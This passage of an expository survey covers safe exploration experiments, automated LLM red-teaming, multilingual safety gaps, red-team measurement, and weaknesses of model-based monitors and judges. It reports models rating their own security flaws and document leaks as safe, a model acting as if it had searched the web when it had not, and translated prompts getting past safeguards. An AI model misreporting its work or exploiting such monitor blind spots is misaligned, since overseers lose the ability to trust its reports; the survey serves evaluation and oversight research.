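The theorem also requires the learner to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the ones it knows. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. If the learner's sense of what is familiar comes from the same training as its other beliefs, a dangerous new situation may look familiar, and then the distance rule will not make it ask the mentor. The random questions give some protection because they also cover situations that look familiar, and they take the mentor's time instead of risking an accident.

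## Experiments with learners that choose their own data

In a simulation, researchers know the true value of every option, including those the learner never tries, so they can deliberately break an assumption behind a safety proof and count the resulting accidents. Fiedler and colleagues did this with SafeOpt to see what happens when programmers set its error bars to a customary two standard deviations instead of calculating the width the proof requires.

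They first tested the error bars without SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each function. They fitted a Gaussian process to each set and checked whether the true function stayed inside the error bars everywhere. On average, it went outside them in 27 percent of trials. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum of 45 possible with that average. The error bars therefore probably failed nearly every time for some functions and hardly ever for most others.

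However, all the readings came from between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole interval. Far from any reading, the usual error bars run from about −2 to 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. Many of the failures may therefore have occurred in places with no data nearby. The 27 percent figure is a poor guide to how often SafeOpt would have an accident, because SafeOpt works outwards from its seed.

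### Accidents in a million runs

Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 queries per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that some options were safe and others were not. With the usual error bars, SafeOpt made an unsafe query in 28.62 percent of runs on the worst function and in 3.95 percent of runs on average across all the functions.

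| How the algorithm certifies options | Runs with an unsafe query | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary error bars | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Calculated error bars, norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Calculated error bars, norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
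| Calculated error bars, norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the recommended option's value lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the figure for the best option.

With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, the average accident rate was 0.86 percent, below the 1 percent that the calculation was meant to allow. But the theorem's 1 percent limit applies to every function, and the rate on the worst one was over 13 percent, so the guarantee failed in a way the average does not show. An engineer tuning one machine has only one function and does not know in advance whether it is a bad one.

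With the correct bound, SafeOpt had no accidents in a million runs, although the guarantee would have permitted 10,000. This extra caution also kept 30 percent of runs from getting started. Doubling the bound for added safety raised that to 68 percent.

The Lipschitz-only method used the same overconfident error bars, but only to choose among options it had already certified, so the error bars caused no accidents. It also performed best, because it could explore freely among those options.

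The perfect safety record in Fiedler and colleagues' experiment doesn't show what happens when *L*, the limit on the rate of change, is too low. They gave every version of the method a good value of *L*, which they found by measuring the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10 percent. With a correct *L* and a correct limit on the noise, the proof already rules out accidents, so the experiment's new evidence is about how well the method explores.

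A badly chosen kernel can also cause accidents, even when the norm bound is right. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale, the distance over which it treats values as closely related, to four times its correct value. SafeOpt then made unsafe queries even with properly calculated error bars. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

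*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a similar result. With a misjudged kernel width, SafeOpt found better options than a rival method that adjusts its caution during the run to meet a target violation rate, but it did so by breaking the safety requirement. The rival reached about 87.5 percent of the best possible value. A developer who compared the two methods by their final results alone would have chosen SafeOpt, despite its safety violations. In the table above, overconfident error bars also led to better final performance than correct ones.

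### Accidents on real machines

In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 papers in which researchers tuned controllers on physical hardware. They report that most practical uses of safe methods still rely on customary error bars, which they think can produce usefully cautious behaviour even without a guarantee of safety.

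There is little evidence on how often misjudged kernel settings cause accidents. For such accidents, Stenger and colleagues cite one study, a 2019 paper on autonomous racing by Wischnewski and colleagues. Twenty-six of the 110 papers used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors, and researchers may be less likely to publish a demonstration that ended in a crash. The lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that the customary settings are safe.

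Many researchers fix the kernel settings before they start. This stops the learner from adjusting its error bars to fit data it chose, but it also prevents a wrong setting from being corrected. Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown system. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the Lipschitz-only method to problems with several safety constraints.

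Accidents are also harder to count in hardware experiments because readings are noisy. Noise can push the reading of a barely safe option below the threshold, making the trial look like an accident. Fiedler and colleagues doubled the noise allowance in their method to prevent such false alarms, since each one might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine. Noise can also hide a real violation by pushing an unsafe option's reading above the threshold.

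*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that safety violations happen mainly while the algorithm is enlarging its safe set, because it is then testing options at the boundary. Wider error bars reduce violations but usually require more trials. For critical equipment, the paper recommends adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or a separate safety filter. A badly chosen kernel cannot disable an interlock that cuts the power at a fixed temperature, because the interlock does not depend on the learner's predictions.

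### A race car that learned from its own driving

Gaussian processes become too slow when a system has many variables and a lot of data, so researchers often replace them with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues did this for a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle made of tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first gathered 25,000 readings as seed data, about seven minutes of driving at 60 readings per second.

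Five neural networks learned to predict the car's motion from the data. The method then looked for a policy that kept the expected harm within a budget according to all five networks. It measured harm by the energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. After the car drove one episode with the new policy, the method added the results to the data and repeated the process.

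Vignola and colleagues did three runs of 75 episodes each. The car improved on the original policy, and its harm, averaged over the three runs, stayed within the limit throughout. A second version that started from the same data but used only the average of the harm estimates caused more harm, because the average can be acceptably low even when one of the five networks predicts a crash.

The experiment is encouraging but small. Even if all 225 episodes stayed within the budget and counted as independent trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.3 percent. The safety proofs do not cover the neural-network version. Five networks that learn from the same data can also all make the same mistake about a place where the car has never driven.

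In a separate set of simulations, the method stayed safe in all 25 runs of each experiment, while a comparison method without the same pessimism broke the limits in some tasks. But the policy that gathered the starting data was allowed to be unsafe, and any accidents it had would not appear in the method's safety record. Those accidents would matter a great deal to anyone repeating the process with a real robot.

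### Seven simulated robots

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow some violations by design. Their method learns a *barrier function*, which gives every state a score. The score must be at most *η* at the start and at least *ν* in every unsafe state, and it must rise by no more than *c* per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within *T* steps is then at most:

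(*η* + *cT*) ÷ *ν*

For example, if the score starts at 0.05, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.0001 per step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 1,000 steps is at most 15 percent.

The method fits these scores to states labelled safe or unsafe, so it needs examples of both. It starts with a random policy instead of a safe seed and corrects the robot's action only once the robot is in an unsafe state, so it learns which states are unsafe partly from the robot entering them.

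| Simulated task | Training steps | Violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Point in training by which 90% had happened | Guaranteed probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 84 | 82% | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 7 | 82% | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 9 | 69% | 0.958 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 12 | 27% | 0.915 |
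| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 175 | 53% | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.9 | 21% | 0.872 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations become much rarer later in training. That is clearly true of the inverted pendulum, where 90 percent of violations happened in the first 7 percent of training. It is much less true of the pendulum and the mountain car, where 90 percent of violations happened in the first 82 percent of training. For these two tasks, the violation rate in the last 18 percent of training was about half the earlier rate.

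The simulated ant, a four-legged robot, shows that safety during training can differ greatly from safety afterwards. Its final policy had no violations in testing and earned far more reward than any of the four comparison methods. But the ant had broken its safety limit more than 100,000 times while learning, which in a simulation wastes only computing time.

These counts also depend heavily on how the researchers define a violation. In a separate test with the hopper, a one-legged robot, lowering the minimum safe height from 0.80 to 0.70 metres reduced violations from 3,745 to zero. Counts from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, especially when one study treats any dip below a height limit as a violation and another permits light collisions.

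### Searching for confident errors

A crash may reveal that a robot's confident prediction of safety was wrong, but nothing comparable happens when a classifier confidently labels a white dog "cat", so someone has to look for the mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who described the white-dog example, also designed a method of searching for such errors.

The method starts with a trained classifier, a pool of cases that it labels with high confidence, and a person who can give the right answer for a limited number of them. It first sorts the pool into groups of cases with similar features and confidence scores. If the classifier's errors have a common cause, such as a lack of white dogs in the training data, many of them should end up in the same group.

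The method then treats the groups as options in a bandit problem. It first gets labels for a few cases from each group. It then uses more of the remaining labels on groups where it has found errors, but still samples the others occasionally. It gives less weight to older results because a group can run out of undiscovered errors.

In tests on text and images, this method found more errors for the same number of labels than choosing cases at random. It also did better than the usual active learning approach of starting with the cases the classifier was least confident about.

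The advantage comes from checking more cases where errors have already turned up. Suppose a classifier is confident about 1,000 cases in ten equal groups, and one group contains 40 errors while the others contain none. Checking 100 cases at random would find about four errors. Checking five cases from each group first would probably reveal the bad group, and taking the remaining 50 cases from that group would bring the total to about 22 errors.

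There is a 7 percent chance that the first five labels from the bad group reveal no errors. A search that then ignored the group would miss all 40 errors, so the method has to keep returning to groups that look clean. If the 40 errors were spread evenly over the ten groups, the grouping would not help.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this kind of search is rewarded equally for every error it finds, so it can use up its labels on dozens of white dogs without discovering a different kind of mistake. They propose rewarding a search for how well the errors it finds represent the cases the classifier is likely to be given. Their method beat the bandit approach by that standard on four datasets.

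Neither kind of search gives a fair estimate of the classifier's overall error rate. In the example, the classifier is wrong on 22 of the 100 checked cases, but its overall error rate is 4 percent. Certifying it would therefore still require a random sample or importance weights.

### People who avoid the wrong bees

The same thing happens to people. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a *learning trap*. In their experiments, participants saw a series of bees and decided whether to approach each one. They earned points for approaching friendly bees and lost points for approaching dangerous ones. If they avoided a bee, they lost no points but did not find out which kind it was.

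The bees varied in several features, and only those with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Suppose the combination is stripes and long wings. Someone who has lost points to a few of these bees may notice only the stripes and decide to avoid all striped bees. Every bee that person then approaches is friendly, so the rule seems to work. If each feature appears on half the bees, independently of the other, the person avoids half of all bees although only a quarter are dangerous.

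This is a false alarm like those behind the hot stove effect, but it spreads further because people attend to only some features. The person has bad experiences only with bees that really are dangerous, then applies the lesson to striped, short-winged bees that would have been friendly. Ignoring irrelevant features usually helps people learn faster, but here the person ignores a feature that matters and then avoids the bees that would show why it matters.

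Participants were less likely to settle on the simple false rule when the experimenters also showed them what the avoided bees would have done. Participants received this feedback whatever they believed, so it was an outside check on their selection of data. Rich and Gureckis tried several other changes that they expected to help, but people continued to settle on the false rule.

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used a similar task to compare young children with adults. The children explored more than the adults and were better at learning the true rule. Like the adults, they predicted that exploring would lead to losses, so they did not explore simply because they failed to see the risk. In both age groups, those who gathered more informative evidence learned more.

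## Tests of AI-assisted red-teaming

A red team tries to find harm rather than avoid it, so it returns to whatever produced harm before and spends less time on areas that look safe. A language model running the search can repeat this choice thousands of times an hour.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind and tested it mainly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It works in a loop:

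1. **Propose.** A language model writes test prompts, starting from examples in vulnerability databases and research papers.
2. **Try.** The system sends each prompt to the target model and records the response.
3. **Grade.** A detector scores the response for six classes of failure, which include leaking private data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming.
4. **Keep.** The system keeps prompts that scored well or that differ from the ones it already has, and the language model writes variations on them.

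The system's assumptions affect every step. It searches only for the six classes of failure in its threat model, using only prompts that the language model can generate. Keeping successful prompts assumes that the next failure will resemble the last one. These three assumptions create a selection loop, and the detector can add a verdict loop because a failure it misses looks like a safe response. Wei and colleagues report that the detector was 89 percent accurate.

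They added one rule requiring variety among the prompts and another requiring failures from most of the six classes. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Failures found | Classes in which it found any | Failures of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No rule requiring variety | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No rule requiring a spread of classes | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
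| No collected starting examples | 28 | 4 of 6 | 6 |

Without the rule about classes, the system still found 44 failures, nearly as many as before, but they all came from two classes, a change that the total alone doesn't show.

### When success crowds out the search

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) prove that rewarding success can stop a search from ever finding something it could otherwise have found. The systems they study search for new knowledge, such as proofs or molecules, but use the same loop of proposing candidates, checking them and keeping those that pass.

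Suppose each probe by a red-teaming model has a 50 percent chance of targeting a class of failure it has already found, a 1 percent chance of targeting a class it has not found yet, and a 49 percent chance of finding nothing. After each probe, the model multiplies the known class's probability by 1.1 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The undiscovered class soon gets almost no probes, and the chance of ever reaching it is only about 14 percent, even if the search never ends. If the probabilities had stayed fixed, the chance of reaching it within 500 probes would have been more than 99 percent.

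The remedy in *NOVA* is to pull the chances part of the way back towards a fixed starting distribution at every update. If the search begins at that distribution, each class always keeps at least this chance:

starting chance × e<sup>−*r*</sup>

Here *r* is the strength of the reward divided by the strength of the pull. If *r* is 2, the class that started at 1 percent never falls below about 0.14 percent, so the search will eventually find it. This provides coverage only for classes that the model had some chance of proposing at the start, because the chance of any other class remains zero.

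### The worst failure rate among the classes tried

A red team may report the highest failure rate it found in any class. Leaving classes out can only make this figure look better or leave it unchanged:

highest rate among the classes tried ≤ highest rate among all classes

If three classes have failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and a fourth, untested class has a rate of 20 percent, the team will report a worst case of about 3 percent. Omitting a class can never raise the true worst-case rate, although a small sample can still overestimate it by chance. Omitting a class can raise or lower an average, since the missing class might be more or less safe than the others.

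### People and programs with the same list of targets

Automation does well when someone else has already decided what to look for. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform where people try to break language models' defences. Across 30 fixed challenges, users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, while those who worked entirely by hand solved it 47.6 percent of the time. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

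Users chose their own methods, so the more skilled or persistent ones may have been more likely to automate. The researchers' first sorting rules make this problem worse, because they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly counted as manual. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

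Wei and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by giving three human experts the same number of queries as the automated system. The experts found 12 failures and the system found 47. Because the number of queries was equal, the system's speed does not explain the difference. But the researchers chose the six classes of failure and designed the system to cover them, so the result provides little evidence about failures outside those classes.

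### The same prompts in five other languages

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such contests cannot show that human red-teamers are unnecessary. A benchmark's developers decide which harms and contexts it includes, usually in English and with Western institutions in mind. Gaikwad uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the population they envisioned and the people who use the system.

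To look for such a gap, Gaikwad gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 test prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in English and five other languages. One program translated the prompts and another labelled the responses safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped 25 prompts about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

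| Language | Unsafe responses to 50 standard prompts | Unsafe responses to 25 prompts with added context | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The 375 prompts in the other languages led to 35 unsafe responses, or 9.3 percent, while the 75 English prompts led to none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If language made no difference, each unsafe response would be as likely to occur in English as in any other language, and the probability that none of the 35 would be in English is at most (5/6)³⁵, or about 0.2 percent. With only 75 English prompts, however, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

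The translation and grading are more serious concerns. Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results and that the experiment covers only one model. Keeping only prompts on which two translation programs broadly agreed changed the rate for each language by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the grader had no similar check. Gaikwad considers the results a lower bound, because machine translation loses slang, local references and the mixing of languages. I think they could instead be too high. A grader that wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless responses in the other languages, and none in English, would have produced the same pattern by itself.

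Gaikwad also claims that automation cannot close the gap from inside a fixed threat model, and that closing it requires evaluators from other contexts. The experiment only partly supports this claim. It kept HarmBench's list of harms, changed the language, and automated the rest with programs that ran on a laptop for about two hours. Someone had to think of adding the languages, but no evaluators from the places where people speak them took part.

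### Fixes after release

Developers may not need a complete threat model, because they can fix problems that appear once people start using a system. Gaikwad accepts that such fixes help. In a 2023 study, translated prompts got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent in the new experiment. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

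Gaikwad replies that developers can fix only the problems they hear about. Incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harm to someone who speaks another language or lives far from any reporter. Faster fixes then mostly help people whose problems already get reported. Residents' crime reports had a similar weakness as a check on police patrols, since residents of some areas report a smaller share of crimes.

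This is a good reason not to rely on incident databases alone. It applies less to a developer's own conversation records, which include cases nobody complained about, but someone still has to examine those records and recognise the harm in them.

### What a success rate measures

Attack success rate, the usual measure of red-teaming, can mislead even with a good threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate has a clear meaning only if researchers specify which goals the attacks represent, under what conditions they occur, and what counts as success.

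One published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they collected only one response. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98 percent. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better. A developer could similarly make a system look safer by allowing fewer tries in a test.

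The grader's errors also affect the rate:

measured rate = *d* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *d* is the share of real failures that the grader detects, and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose two systems both fail half the time. If *d* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the first system, its measured failure rate is 46 percent. If *d* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 for the second, its measured rate is 60 percent. The grader is 80 percent accurate on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that the gap between the measured rates comes from grading errors.

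A threat model can also include things that are not failures. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activity that another study had treated as harmful. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A system that answered all ten would have looked much less safe than it was.

### Twelve classes in a thousand probes

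A red team can use *Good-Turing estimation* to help decide when to stop. The method uses the classes of failure that have appeared only once to estimate the chance that the next probe will reveal a new one. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing.

Suppose 1,000 probes reveal 12 classes of failure, three of which appeared only once. The estimate is:

classes seen once ÷ number of probes = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 percent

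This works because we can set aside any one of the 1,000 probes and treat it as the next one. That probe would reveal a new class only if none of the other 999 had found the class, which is true of exactly three probes. The calculation does not use the total of 12 classes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general error bound for the estimate, which is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 probes at 95 percent confidence. The bound is very cautious because it covers every possible distribution of classes. A team can get a tighter bound by deciding in advance to split the probes. If it lists the classes found in the first 500 and the next 500 reveal no others, it can be 95 percent confident that the chance of another probe finding a class not on the list is below about 0.6 percent.

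In practice, testers check the results as they go and may stop when the numbers look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the rate of new classes that remains valid however often testers look. The method works like a gambler betting repeatedly that new classes are rarer than some rate *u*. In the simplest version, each probe multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + *u* if it reveals nothing new, and by *u* if it reveals a new class. If new classes are at least as common as *u*, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake, so reaching it is good evidence that they are rarer. When *u* is 1 percent, this takes about 300 probes in a row with nothing new. The full method combines bets of different sizes and starting times, so that discoveries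 early in testing set the gambler back less.

Li and colleagues tried the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 classes. The method needed an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to establish that the chance of a new class was below 10 percent. Real failures can therefore have a long tail of rare classes, unlike the 12 in the example.

The estimate also depends on how the testers define a class. If they decide that the three classes seen once are versions of the same failure, that failure has appeared three times and no class has appeared only once. The estimate then falls from 0.3 percent to zero, although the system has not changed.

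The Good-Turing calculation assumes that the next probe is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A search that repeats its successes breaks this assumption. It may produce few one-off findings because it no longer covers other areas, and the estimate will then be low even if many failures remain there. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that when a software-testing program adapts to what it has already found, the standard estimates fall well below the true risk, and engineers may need to test many times longer than those estimates suggest.

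Users can also behave differently from the testers. Suppose 5 percent of requests come from people who use the system in ways that no probe resembled, and 10 percent of those requests would reveal a new class. The overall chance that a request reveals a new class is then about 0.8 percent instead of 0.3 percent, but the thousand probes contain no sign of this. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and use only if the testers know how large it is. The method also treats every new class alike, so a trivial error counts as much as a catastrophe.

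### Checks that widened the search

People from other contexts have found failures that a standard threat model missed. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries from 155 African experts, which showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a similar result for JailBench, a benchmark designed around Chinese. Because the evaluators' backgrounds and the languages changed together, neither result shows that the backgrounds mattered more.

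Independent teams can help even when they speak the same language. Wei and colleagues' starting examples came from other people's discoveries. Without those examples, the system found 28 failures instead of 47 and missed two of the six classes. Gaikwad gives an older example from cryptography, where specialists had concentrated on the mathematics. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later identified classes of hardware weakness that the mathematical tests did not cover.

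The best measured evidence comes from records of ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. They also tested prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the replayed conversations gave the right direction 92 percent of the time and the selected prompts 54 percent. The selected prompts may have done worse because a new model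 can overcome old failures and acquire others.

The replayed conversations would also have revealed a failure that was not on OpenAI's list. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues established only afterwards that the replays would have revealed this, and it is a single, fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of the same behaviour per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

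Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records, but they can do something similar with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used a collection from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, and they were right about 64 percent of the time. Even a sample of one million conversations from the company's own records will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

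When a developer replays real conversations, the red team no longer chooses the cases, but a person or a model still has to grade the replies. Williams and colleagues used the same model-based graders for the forecasts and for the results after release. If those graders cannot recognise some kind of failure, it will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate.

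## Experiments with models that grade models

A language model may rate the same piece of work differently depending on where the work appears in a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured this effect in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated actions, such as changes to a program, in three formats:

- **New conversation.** The user presents the action and asks for a rating.
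- **Previous turn.** The action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In some tests the model rated its own action, and in others the researchers inserted another model's action into the conversation as if the rater had produced it.

The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automated tests that show whether a proposed fix works. GPT-5 wrote fixes and then rated them. The ratings were judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

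| Where GPT-5 rated its own fixes | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The ratings of failing fixes rose more than those of working ones, which is why it became harder to tell them apart.

The other settings had no automated tests for ground truth, but some of the shifts were very large. In one, models were five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw if they had just written it. In another, a model handled company email and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before it answered made no consistent difference.

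Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure code in a new conversation and told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or did not mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other across the three conditions. The bias seems to depend on the model's work appearing in the conversation as its own reply, though the experiments do not show why.

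### Why fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks actions for problems, on a fixed set of examples from other models or from people. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the fixes as Claude's own. A developer who saw that result would conclude that these formats are harmless, and then use them in a system where the model rates fixes it wrote itself.

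Suppose a company accepts any fix rated at least 7. On a fixed set of examples, failing fixes get an average rating of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 2 percent of them reach 7. If the model rates its own failing fixes 1.5 points higher, about 16 percent will be accepted. The fixed set could not have revealed this at any size, because it contained none of the model's own new fixes. Its coverage is incomplete even if it includes every kind of software bug.

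Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. Khullar and colleagues also found it in computer-use scenarios they had written themselves. All their tests were short, so the size of the effect in an agent's long working session is unknown.

Copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating removes the bias, which is defined as the difference from the rating given in a new conversation. This takes a little more computation, because a follow-up question can reuse computation from the original conversation.

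Rating fixes in a new conversation does not remove mistakes that the model would make in any conversation. If a model wrongly treats a function as sorting a list from smallest to largest, it will use the function incorrectly and miss the error when it reviews the code. GPT-5 can't have made many such mistakes on the SWE-bench problems, because its ratings in a new conversation separated good fixes from bad ones so well. But a fix counted as good if it passed the automated tests, so this result doesn't cover bugs that the tests also missed.

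Asking a judge to review its verdict can help correct mistakes that it is able to recognise. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges criticised their own first verdicts for a particular bias, such as favouring long answers, and then judged again. One model's accuracy on tests of that bias rose from 76 to 92 percent. In most combinations of model and bias, this worked better than criticism from a separate model trained to detect bias. A judge may well be able to distinguish length from quality but fail to do so in its first verdict. Reviewing the verdict is much less likely to help when the judge cannot identify the right answer.

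### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-attribution bias, but two models can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often they do. They started from an existing measure called *error consistency*:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

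Here, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a judge and the model it grades are each right on 90 percent of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 92 percent, *k* is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or 0.56, and both are wrong on 6 percent. The judge is then wrong on 60 percent of the questions that the graded model gets wrong, instead of 10 percent, although its overall accuracy is the same.

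A judge can catch a model's mistake even when its own answer is also wrong. If the correct answer is A, the model answers B, and the judge would answer C, the judge will still mark B wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

They then had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers to thousands of exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because good judges resemble good models, which deserve high marks. After they controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, still too large to attribute to chance.

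In one example, Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge and passed 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same questions were asked as multiple-choice, with known answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model got 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the pattern may differ for current models doing open-ended work.

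If it does hold, adding judges will help less than people might expect. Suppose three judges each miss a certain kind of mistake 20 percent of the time. A majority vote will miss it about 10 percent of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time, the same as one judge, if they all miss it in the same cases.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many verdicts from a judge model with a few human grades. Humans grade a random sample of the cases the judge graded, and comparing the two sets of grades gives an estimate of the judge's average error. The method then subtracts this estimate from the judge's result.

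Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of a model's 10,000 answers. People grade a random 200 of them, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 174 | 4 |
| Humans fail | 16 | 6 |

The judge has wrongly passed 8 percent of the sample and wrongly failed 2 percent. The corrected pass rate is therefore 95 − 8 + 2, or 89 percent. Its variance is:

0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000 + (0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) ÷ 200

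The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, which is tiny because there are so many verdicts. The second is the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on only 200 human grades and is about a hundred times larger. The 95 percent margin of error is 4.3 percentage points.

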